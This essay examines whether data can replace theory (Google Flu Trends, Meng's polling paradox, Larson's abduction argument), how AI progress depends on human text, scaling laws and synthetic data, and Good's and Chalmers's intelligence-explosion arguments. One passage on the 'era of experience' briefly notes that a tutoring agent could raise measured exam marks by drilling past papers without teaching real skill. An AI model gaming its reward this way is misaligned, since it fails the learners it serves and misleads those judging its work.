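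"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" was right about the value of large amounts of data but wrong to advise against abstract representations. It recommended working with the words themselves, because abstract representations that a program invents for itself are hard to learn or check. Neural networks learn exactly such representations, and they have replaced methods based on counting words and phrases. A network that forms its own abstractions is closer to having a theory than a table of memorized phrases is.

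Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier presented the idea to a general audience in their book *Big Data* (2013). They did not accept that theory had ended, but they argued that analysts could now use all the data on a subject instead of a sample, tolerate errors in exchange for scale, and often settle for knowing what happens without knowing why.

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for machine knowledge, but their claims fit together as follows.

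1. Data on some subjects is now nearly complete, so analysts need not choose a sample or decide beforehand what matters.
2. Algorithms can find patterns in such data without a human hypothesis.
3. A pattern that predicts well is good enough to act on, even if nobody can explain it.
4. Predicting well without an explanation is a kind of knowledge.
5. Some of the patterns involve too many variables for a person to find or follow.

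It follows that machines can know things that people cannot.

History gives some support to acting on unexplained patterns. Calude and Longo recount in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016) that some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses by about 1200, centuries before Newton. Chinese doctors noticed in the tenth century that a mild smallpox infection protected people from a severe one, and they used this long before anyone knew about microbes. Whether the doctors "knew" that inoculation worked depends partly on what the word means. Anyone who thinks knowledge requires understanding will reject the fourth premise and say an unexplained predictor is only a useful instrument.

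### Theory inside the methods

Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, who co-wrote the 2009 article, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." He also reports that when he asked about Anderson's article, Anderson said he had been "going for a reaction". The extreme version of the claim may therefore never have had a sincere defender, though many people took it seriously.

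Norvig objects that every use of data relies on some theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses. To predict the next toss from this, one has to assume that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect coins. A spelling corrector can learn from data, but its designers have already assumed that people get one letter wrong more often than five.

Fernando Pereira, another of the three, made the same objection in 2008. *Chris Anderson* (2008), a post on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's blog, quotes his reply that without constraints from scientific theory, "all that number crunching will just memorize the experimental data". Venter's work was a poor example of science without theory because his methods depended on statistical models of genomes and evolution. An unfamiliar stretch of DNA is evidence of a new species only because biologists already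 know how organisms inherit DNA and how much of it relatives share. Shalizi added that particle physicists had been handling petabytes of data for years, and that theory seemed to matter more in their field as a result.

Two other criticisms concern the data itself. The geographer Rob Kitchin argued in 2014 that people rely on theory before any analysis, when they decide what a sensor, form or website will record. danah boyd and Kate Crawford argued in 2012 that data loses its meaning outside its context. Phone records may show that a man spends more time with his colleagues than with his wife, but an analyst who equates time with closeness will misjudge the marriage. The records are accurate, and collecting more of them would not correct the mistake.

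These objections show that analysis needs some theory, but not that it needs a detailed theory of each subject. In language technology, data replaced most of the theory that researchers had expected to need. The assumptions behind a spelling corrector fit into a few sentences, while an informal and still incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known test of correlation without explanation was Google Flu Trends, which estimated how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports on how many people see a doctor with flu-like symptoms, but the figures usually arrive about two weeks late, whereas people who feel ill search the web immediately. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past data points from the CDC and used 45 of the best matches to estimate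 the current level of flu.

Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, so its engineers revised it. The revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. Its estimates were more than 50 per cent too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season they were more than double the CDC's figure for doctor visits.

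One cause was that there were 50 million candidate search terms and only 1,152 data points. The data covered only a few winters, so any search that became more common every winter would match the flu, even if it had nothing to do with illness. The engineers found searches about high-school basketball, a winter sport, among the good matches and removed them by hand. This was a use of theory, because the correlation alone could not show that basketball doesn't cause flu. Removing them didn't solve the problem, though. The first version still partly detected winter, which explains why it missed a pandemic that began in spring.

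The long run of overestimates probably had another cause, which was that Google kept changing its search engine, with 86 changes reported in June and July 2012 alone. In 2011 it began suggesting further searches to users, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes probably led more people to search for flu and its treatments, even though no more of them were ill. Press coverage of a bad flu season may have contributed, but it cannot explain errors that lasted two years.

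A simple projection from old CDC reports, adjusted for the time of year, had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google's estimates. Even reports three weeks old gave better estimates than the searches did. These results support the usual conclusion that Google's correlations failed, but not that theory would have succeeded, because the projection was also a correlation and used no theory of how influenza spreads. Its advantage was that the CDC had designed its data to measure flu. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information that the official reports lacked.

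Google Flu Trends therefore counts against treating found data as a substitute for measurement and trusting a correlation without knowing what keeps it stable. It is weaker evidence against data-driven prediction in general. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who diagnosed its faults, wrote in *Twitter* (2014), a short reply to other scientists, that these problems were not inherent to big data.

### Correlations that come from size alone

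Calude and Longo offer a mathematical objection that would apply even to perfectly accurate data. They show that any large enough data set must contain regularities, whatever its subject and even if the data are random.

Their simplest example uses strings of zeros and ones. The string 01100110 has no three identical digits that are equally spaced. Adding a zero puts zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a one puts ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 possible nine-digit strings contain such a pattern. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any length, showing that every string contains a pattern of that length if the string is long enough.

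Ramsey's theorem also guarantees patterns in relationships. At any party of six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. One guest, Anna, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or none of them do and the three are all strangers. If three are strangers to her instead, the same reasoning works with acquaintances and strangers swapped. The result holds whoever the guests are. Likewise, a large enough database must contain a group of items that are all related to each other in the same way.

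Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They argue that most correlations are spurious because most possible databases are random, meaning that no program can describe them more briefly than by listing their contents. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one string in 2^m can be shortened by more than m digits. The chance that a string of 2,048 digits can be shortened by 13.6 per cent is below 1 in 10^82.

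The theorems are correct, but they are a weak guide to real databases. They can require enormous amounts of data. For twenty identical digits at equal distances, even the conjectured upper limit is 2^400 digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is also doubtful that results about all possible databases apply to actual ones. Calude and Longo take their figure of 13.6 per cent from a test of how much ordinary compression software shrinks files. Random strings almost never shrink that much, so if typical files do, they are not random, and a count of all possible strings reveals little about the correlations in them.

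Chance alone produces meaningless patterns in much smaller data sets. A random string of only 10,000 digits contains about five of those twenty-digit patterns on average. If an analyst compares every pair among 1,000 unrelated variables, such as cheese consumption and drownings, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand will find about 500 correlations in the 499,500 pairs. With 10,000 variables it will find about 50,000. Adding variables therefore makes a database more misleading, but adding observations of the same variables makes chance correlations weaker, and testing a pattern on new data exposes most of the rest.

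Calude and Longo also criticize prediction by analogy, which means finding a past situation like the present one and expecting the same sequel. In a system with many parts, close repeats are extremely rare. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and each second one ball picked at random switches urns, the expected wait until all of them are back in the first urn is about three trillion times the age of the universe. Calude and Longo gave weather forecasting as an example of a problem too complex for this approach. Yet in 2023 a neural network from Google DeepMind, trained on four decades of past weather, outperformed the leading physics-based forecast on most measures up to ten days ahead. The network had learned how weather patterns change from one step to the next, so it didn't need an exact repeat. It still depended on physics indirectly, because scientists had used a physical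 model to fill the gaps in its training data.

Calude and Longo conclude that data analysis can enrich the scientific method but not replace it. Norvig holds the same view.

### How 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

The idea that data can be nearly complete has a more exact critic in the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the difference between the average in a data set and the average in the whole population:

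error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data covers, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ on the question. ρ (rho) is the correlation between what a person would answer and whether that person is in the data. If supporters of one candidate are less willing to talk to pollsters, ρ is not zero. The formula is exact as long as the recorded answers are true.

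Meng applied it to the US presidential election of 2016. There were about 231.6 million eligible voters, and he guessed that all the polls of the final weeks together might have reached one per cent of them, or 2,315,570 people. With f at 0.01, the square root is about 9.95. In an even race σ is 0.5. From a large election survey, Meng estimated that ρ was about 0.005 in size for Donald Trump's voters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. The error is then

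0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The typical error of a truly random sample of m people is 0.5/√m, which also comes to 0.025 when m is about 400. By this measure, the 2.3 million answers are worth no more than 400 random ones.

The size of the data also hides selection bias. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an analyst who ignored the bias would be almost certain that a wrong result was right. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

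Meng points out that a correlation of 0.005 isn't small when the response rate is only one per cent. With that correlation, about 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05 per cent of everyone else, so his supporters were nearly a tenth less likely to respond. If the gap were a tenth as large, the 2.3 million answers would still be only as informative as a random sample of 40,000, a 98 per cent reduction in effective sample size.

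Random selection avoids this because it keeps ρ extremely small, typically below 0.0001 in a population of this size. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough if the soup is well stirred, however large the pot. Without random selection, population size matters. For a given ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. If people answer or refuse polls in the same way, the results will therefore be more misleading in a large country than in a small one.

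The formula also shows when the enthusiasts are right. If the data covers everybody, f is 1 and the error is zero. Meng compares government or company records covering 80 per cent of a population with a one-per-cent survey that 60 per cent of people answer. The records give the better estimate unless their selection correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's, which he thinks would be unusual. But with a correlation of 0.05, records on half the population, or 115 million Americans, would give an estimate no more accurate than 400 random answers.

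Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in the data took part. An analyst has to learn about the missing people from another source, such as an election result, a random sample or a theory of who stays away. This is the most damaging objection to the premise of complete data, since it applies to any collection that people joined by choice and gets worse in larger populations. However, it applies only to estimates of a population average. A spam filter, for example, can work well without being trained on a representative sample of the world's email, as long as new messages resemble those it learned from.

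### Larson's argument from abduction

These criticisms concern conclusions that people draw from data. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson extended them to artificial intelligence. He argued that systems that learn from data lack a kind of reasoning that general intelligence requires. He concluded that more data would not supply it, so there was no reason to expect such systems to lead to superintelligence or a singularity.

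He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets streets and it is raining, then the street is getting wet. Induction draws a rule from many cases. If the street was wet after every rainfall so far, we infer that rain wets streets. Abduction, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce identified in the nineteenth century, guesses at an explanation. If the street is wet, perhaps it rained. The guess can be wrong, and a good reasoner notices when something doesn't fit. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, an article on the book, gives an example in which the street is wet but the sun is out and the pavement is dry. The observer sees a street-cleaning tanker parked nearby, drops the idea of rain, and concludes that the tanker wetted the road.

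According to Larson, early AI researchers relied on deduction, writing down facts and rules for a program to apply. He dates the switch to induction to around 2000, when big data made it more productive, in the Mind Matters interview *Did Alan Turing's Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?* (2021). But in machine learning, he told TechTalks, "the inferences have to be in the data", and people routinely make inferences that are not in the data. He argues that adding rules to a learning system would not solve this, because deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct and no combination of two produces the third.

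His test case was "the box is in the pen", a sentence that the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used decades earlier. Broad (2021) reports in *Ghosts in the machine*, a review of the book, that Google Translate still rendered "pen" as *stylo*, the French word for a writing instrument, which is the more common meaning. A person knows that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen and guesses that this pen is an enclosure.

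The Wire Science's review, *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability of True AI*, notes that Larson was arguing against the belief that machine intelligence is bound to come. He did not say that it is impossible. The review also criticizes him for never defining intelligence, which makes it hard to say what would prove him wrong.

A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, reduces the book to the premises that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that nobody knows how to program abduction. It concludes that computers don't have human-level intelligence. The argument is invalid without the further premise that a machine can only do what somebody knows how to program. Machine learning shows that this premise is false. Nobody knew how to write a face-recognition program from first principles, but engineers produced one by training it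 on examples.

Larson tries to fill the gap with his claim about formal distinctness, but he confuses how a system acquires an ability with the ability itself. Training a neural network is induction, since it adjusts parameters to fit past cases, but the trained network need not reason by induction about a new case. Evolution also worked only by keeping what had succeeded in the past, yet it produced animals that can guess at explanations.

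### The argument since 2021

Language models soon learned to choose the right meaning in sentences like Bar-Hillel's. That alone is weak evidence, since the sentence and its explanation appear in many books and articles. Mathematics provides a harder test, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems whose proofs were not in any data. Larson was wrong if he meant that a learning system can reach only conclusions that its data already contains. He may have meant only that the data must contain the material needed to reach a conclusion, but this is also true of human mathematicians, who begin by studying other people's work.

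Finding a proof requires guessing which of endless possible intermediate statements are worth trying, which is very close to Larson's own description of abduction. A defender of Larson could object that proofs are deductions, so a machine that finds one has not shown any abduction, but deduction is only how one checks a proof. Programming systems now make similar guesses when software crashes. They propose a cause, change the code, run it again, and look for another cause if the crash returns.

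Some philosophers argue that such guesses only look like abduction. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi and colleagues (2025) accept that large language models, which write text by predicting the next word, can help people generate ideas, but argue that the models "cannot identify truth or verify their explanations". This may be true of a model that only writes text, but it is less clear for a system that can run a program or check each step of a proof with software, because the system as a whole then verifies its guesses.

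The dispute depends on whether abduction is defined by its results or by how a system reaches them. If producing good explanations that nobody had recorded is enough, then machines reason abductively. If abduction requires an inner grasp of meaning, perhaps they don't, but then its absence is no longer a basis for predicting which problems machines will fail to solve, and Larson's argument about the limits of the technology depends on such predictions.

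*The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (2026) says that all models "converge on the center of the distribution", meaning that they tend to produce what is typical of their data. This is a reasonable complaint about much machine-written prose, but a proof that mathematicians had looked for and not found is not typical of the data. The paper also says that engineers have mostly worked around the problem of grounding, which is how a word such as "cup" comes to refer to an actual cup. The mathematical results do not answer that objection, because mathematical objects are not physical.

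Only the part of Larson's argument about recorded data alone still holds. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* appeared when the leading language models learned almost entirely by predicting existing text. Newer systems also train by trial and error, test many approaches before answering, and use outside tools to check their work. Their success does not show that more text alone would have been enough, and developers' decision to add these methods suggests that it would not have been. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on AI and business strategy, similarly argues that just because people describe breakthroughs in text doesn't mean that anyone can find the next one by mining text.

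Larson's case against inevitability also holds in part. Mathematics and programming suit machines because tests soon expose wrong guesses. There is no quick test for an explanation of why a war began or a company failed, so success with proofs is limited evidence of how well machines will explain such things. It is therefore uncertain how far the methods will reach, but Larson claimed much more when he called attempts to combine deduction and induction "always doomed to fail".

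Anderson predicted that computers would provide reliable answers without explanations, and in weather forecasting and translation they largely do. But mathematics is the field where machines have most clearly gone beyond what people had achieved, and there they did so by producing theory, since a proof is an explanation in which every step can be inspected.

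## How far AI progress depends on human data

Even AI systems that prove theorems first learned from human-written text. If AI can improve only by learning from more of this text, progress will stop when the supply runs out, perhaps long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Researchers can test part of this claim by measuring how much a system improves when it gets more data.

### From labelled photographs to the public web

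In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that tens of thousands of online workers had sorted by what they showed. An annual contest used 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, and its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Companies then moved heavily into deep learning, although the statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that other methods could have produced the same jump.

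ImageNet, a dataset of labelled pictures, could grow only as fast as people labelled them. Language models can learn from unlabelled text, so their training data could grow with the web. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an English token averages about 0.8 words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at more than 100 trillion tokens and notes that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text.

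### The scaling law of 2022

A developer with a fixed budget of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the laboratory DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

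L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth and zero for certainty. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite training text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

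The published values for the Chinchilla scaling formula, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The program that searched for the best values had stopped too early, and rounding β to two digits worsened the fit. The claimed precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

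Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of DeepMind's own test model, Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Doubling the text three times, without changing the model's size, has this effect:

| Training tokens | Data penalty | Loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 | |
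| 2.8 trillion | 0.058 | 1.957 | 0.017 |
| 5.6 trillion | 0.045 | 1.944 | 0.013 |
| 11.2 trillion | 0.035 | 1.934 | 0.010 |

Each doubling of the training text takes twice as much new text as the previous doubling and improves the model by about a fifth less. Eight times as much text raises the probability the model typically gives the correct token from 13.9 to 14.5 per cent. Infinite text would raise it only to 15.0 per cent.

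Small differences in loss can still matter a lot. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used the same computing power as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points better on a broad test of exam questions. Loss is averaged over all tokens, including many easy ones, and a few hard ones may decide whether an answer is right.

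Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a hundred times more computing power calls for ten times more parameters and ten times more text. An influential analysis from 2020 had recommended putting most extra computing power into larger models. Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises error for a given amount of training computation, while a smaller model trained on extra text needs less computing power to run afterwards.

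Researchers are still revising the scaling law. A new fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) puts E at about 1.9 and β at about 0.44 to 0.46. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that predicts most of its test cases better. Doubling the text removes 18 per cent of the data penalty with the original β, 22 per cent with the 2024 value and up to 27 per cent with the latest, so returns diminish in every version. These formulas describe only how well a model predicts existing text, not how good it might become at things nobody has written down.

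### The argument from a finite stock

The scaling law can be used to argue against a coming singularity. On this argument, progress must stall because models improve by training on more text, the text has to come from people, and people write far too slowly to keep up.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to estimate when AI developers would run short of human-written text for training. They started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text each. After allowing for the uncertainty in every figure, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion tokens. They judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text was good enough to use, but that training on the same text several times could make it as useful as up to five times as much new text. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch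 AI, the research group that published the study, gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would take them to 330 trillion in four years. The study's median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, or about a year sooner if developers train on more text than the 20-token rule recommends. Hiring writers would barely help, because ten million people typing all day for a year would produce only 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

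Newer estimates suggest that the shortage is closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and finds that training sets are already approaching that limit. Much of the gap between 10 and 300 trillion arises because the larger figure includes more ordinary web pages and allows for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computing power developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. By the square-root rule, four times the computing power requires twice as much text, so demand for text doubles each year.

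Better methods can get more out of a given amount of text. In the same paper, researchers trained larger models on only 200 million tokens and combined the predictions of several. The usual method would have needed about five times as much text to do as well. If demand doubles every year, a single fivefold saving postpones the shortage by little more than two years. Video could supply more tokens than text does, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers still need better ways to learn from it.

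The argument's claims about data supply therefore hold up well, but its premise that training data must come from people is weak. Villalobos and colleagues themselves rejected that premise and thought AI developers would probably overcome the shortage.

### Machine-written text

Synthetic data, which is training data that machines produce, is plentiful. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained on synthetic data may get worse with each generation.

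In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every passage. They trained the next generation on those continuations, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled sentences about architecture. The ninth generation after it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

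Models trained on the output of other models can lose rare words by chance alone. Suppose that one word in 1,000 in some text is "heron", and that a model reproduces every frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 words, "heron" will be missing 37 per cent of the time, and a later model trained only on that output can't learn the word. If each new model is trained only on 1,000 words written by the one before, eventually only one word will be left.

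The experiment was harsher than normal practice. OPT-125m is tiny, the researchers had it favour the most likely continuations, and in the main test they kept none of the original articles in the training data. When they mixed in a random tenth of the original articles at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, errors grew. When the researchers kept everything, errors stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so even the starting point was synthetic.)

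A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up half the data in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. Its contribution to the squared error is proportional to the square of that share, so the total is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., a sum that never exceeds 1.65. Accumulation did not work as well for every kind of model. In a test with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

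Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled and then levelled off, and disagreed about whether it showed collapse or its avoidance. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophe is easy to avoid, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

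Nobody has settled how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard assumptions the human share can shrink towards zero without harm, but also constructs cases where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtering out bad synthetic data by comparing it with a narrow set of real examples can speed up the loss of variety. For example, a hospital that keeps only the synthetic records resembling its own patients would discard records of diseases it has never treated.

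Developers now routinely make synthetic data by having a model rewrite human documents as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that the best share of rewrites in web-text training rose from under 10 per cent in small training runs to 32 per cent in their largest. The model from that run predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that did the rewriting, although it used about a tenth as much training computation. In another test, they limited all the models to the same five billion tokens of human text. Those that also trained on rewrites by a model of their own size beat those that trained only on repeats of the originals.

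A copy can therefore be better than its source, which the photocopy comparison would not predict. But the facts still come from people. Rewriting a document gives the model more ways to learn its contents, but adds little that wasn't already in the document or the rewriting model. For the human text in their second test, Roberts and colleagues used only web pages collected before 2023, to exclude most machine-written text. As AI output fills the web, text from before then becomes harder to replace.

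### Problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can produce original data. A model tries a problem many times, and a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code or verifying a proof line by line. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker rejects bad proofs, so they do not accumulate. *SynthSentry* (2026), a survey of remedies for collapse, reports more generally that models resume improving with more synthetic data when something can verify it.

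People still supply the problems, the rules of proof and usually the starting ability. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If it never succeeds, a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives it nothing to learn from. Most models reach occasional success by training on human text first. Board games are an exception. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games, but it needed only a few rules and could play millions of games quickly.

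### The "era of experience"

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They want AI to learn by trial and error in ordinary life, as it already does in games and proofs. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent but rarely better than people, because new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from human data. Human ratings also limit a system, since a rater who prefers familiar methods will mark down a better one that looks odd. They suggest that a system trained on the best thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it.

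Silver and Sutton's alternative is an AI agent that acts over months or years and learns from measured results. A health assistant would learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam marks. A small amount of human data would guide a large amount of independent learning. The user states a goal, and the system combines measurements into a reward that fits the goal, then corrects that reward over time based on the user's satisfaction. People are often also part of the agent's environment, as when someone reports whether a cake tasted good.

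Experience is slow to gather outside a computer. Software can check a proof in seconds, but a health assistant may need six weeks to see whether a diet works. AlphaProof produced a hundred million proofs, and the same number of six-week diet trials would take more than eleven million person-years. Simulations are faster but contain only what their designers understood. Measurements can also mislead. For example, a language tutor can raise exam marks by drilling students on past papers without teaching them to hold a conversation.

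Silver told a conference in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", Physics World reported. In 2026 he founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build what it calls a superlearner. Its investor Sequoia Capital describes the aim as discovering all knowledge "without relying on human data". This aim goes further than his paper with Sutton, which keeps human goals and feedback in the design.

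### Progress as human text ran short

AI progress did not slow in 2025 and 2026. Systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and took on programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, while the stock of public text grew by a few per cent a year. The simplest version of the argument, that ability rises only with the quantity of human text, is therefore wrong.

The forecast of a shortage may still be right. Its median date is two years away, and the leading developers rarely disclose what they train on. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was already slowing, as one would expect from a law of diminishing returns. Trial and error, rewritten text and more computation per answer compensated for the slowdown. This fits Kurzweil's argument that a new method takes over as progress from an old one slows, though another may not follow when progress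 from these methods slows too.

Replacing human data with measured results works less well in medicine and public policy, where results arrive slowly and have many causes, than in mathematics and programming. In literature or ethics there is no agreed result to measure, so the reward has to be somebody's opinion, which brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton describe. Researchers are trying to train separate models to judge work in such fields, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this approach largely theoretical.

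When a language has few written texts, a model has little to rewrite into new training data. The existing data also contains few examples of rarer words and idioms, which are the first to disappear when models are trained on other models' output. No program can reliably check whether a new sentence sounds natural, so improvement still depends on people who speak the language.

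## The singularity as machines improving machines

People devised the methods that kept AI improving as human text ran short. AI systems now do part of that work, and the best-known argument for a singularity is about what would happen if they did all of it.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In 1965 Good concluded that a machine better than people at every intellectual task, including the design of machines, would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. He called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers tend to drop that condition, though Marcus quotes it in full in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

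Good's argument leaves out a step, because a machine might design better than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the step in *The Singularity*. If the machine designs better than people do, it can produce something better than the best machine people can produce. People produced the machine, so it can produce something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

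Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines only get faster. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those processors, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Growth is then hyperbolic, and speed would become infinite after four years if there were no physical limits. Walsh objects that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. But a program that can already do research would get more of it done at double speed.

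Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, within further decades.
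4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them.

### Will machines reach human level, and can they go past it?

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer program can do what a brain does. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't need a conventional computer, because engineers could copy whatever physical process the brain uses. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone,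 so his argument doesn't depend on whether a machine would be conscious. Someone who thinks a non-physical mind steers the brain can still reject the premise that the brain is a machine.

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Walsh, who doubts the singularity, predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass people in thirty or forty years. Now that AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, few participants in the debate dispute that machines will reach human-level intelligence, though the same systems still fail at some things most people find easy.

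The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method people use to create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

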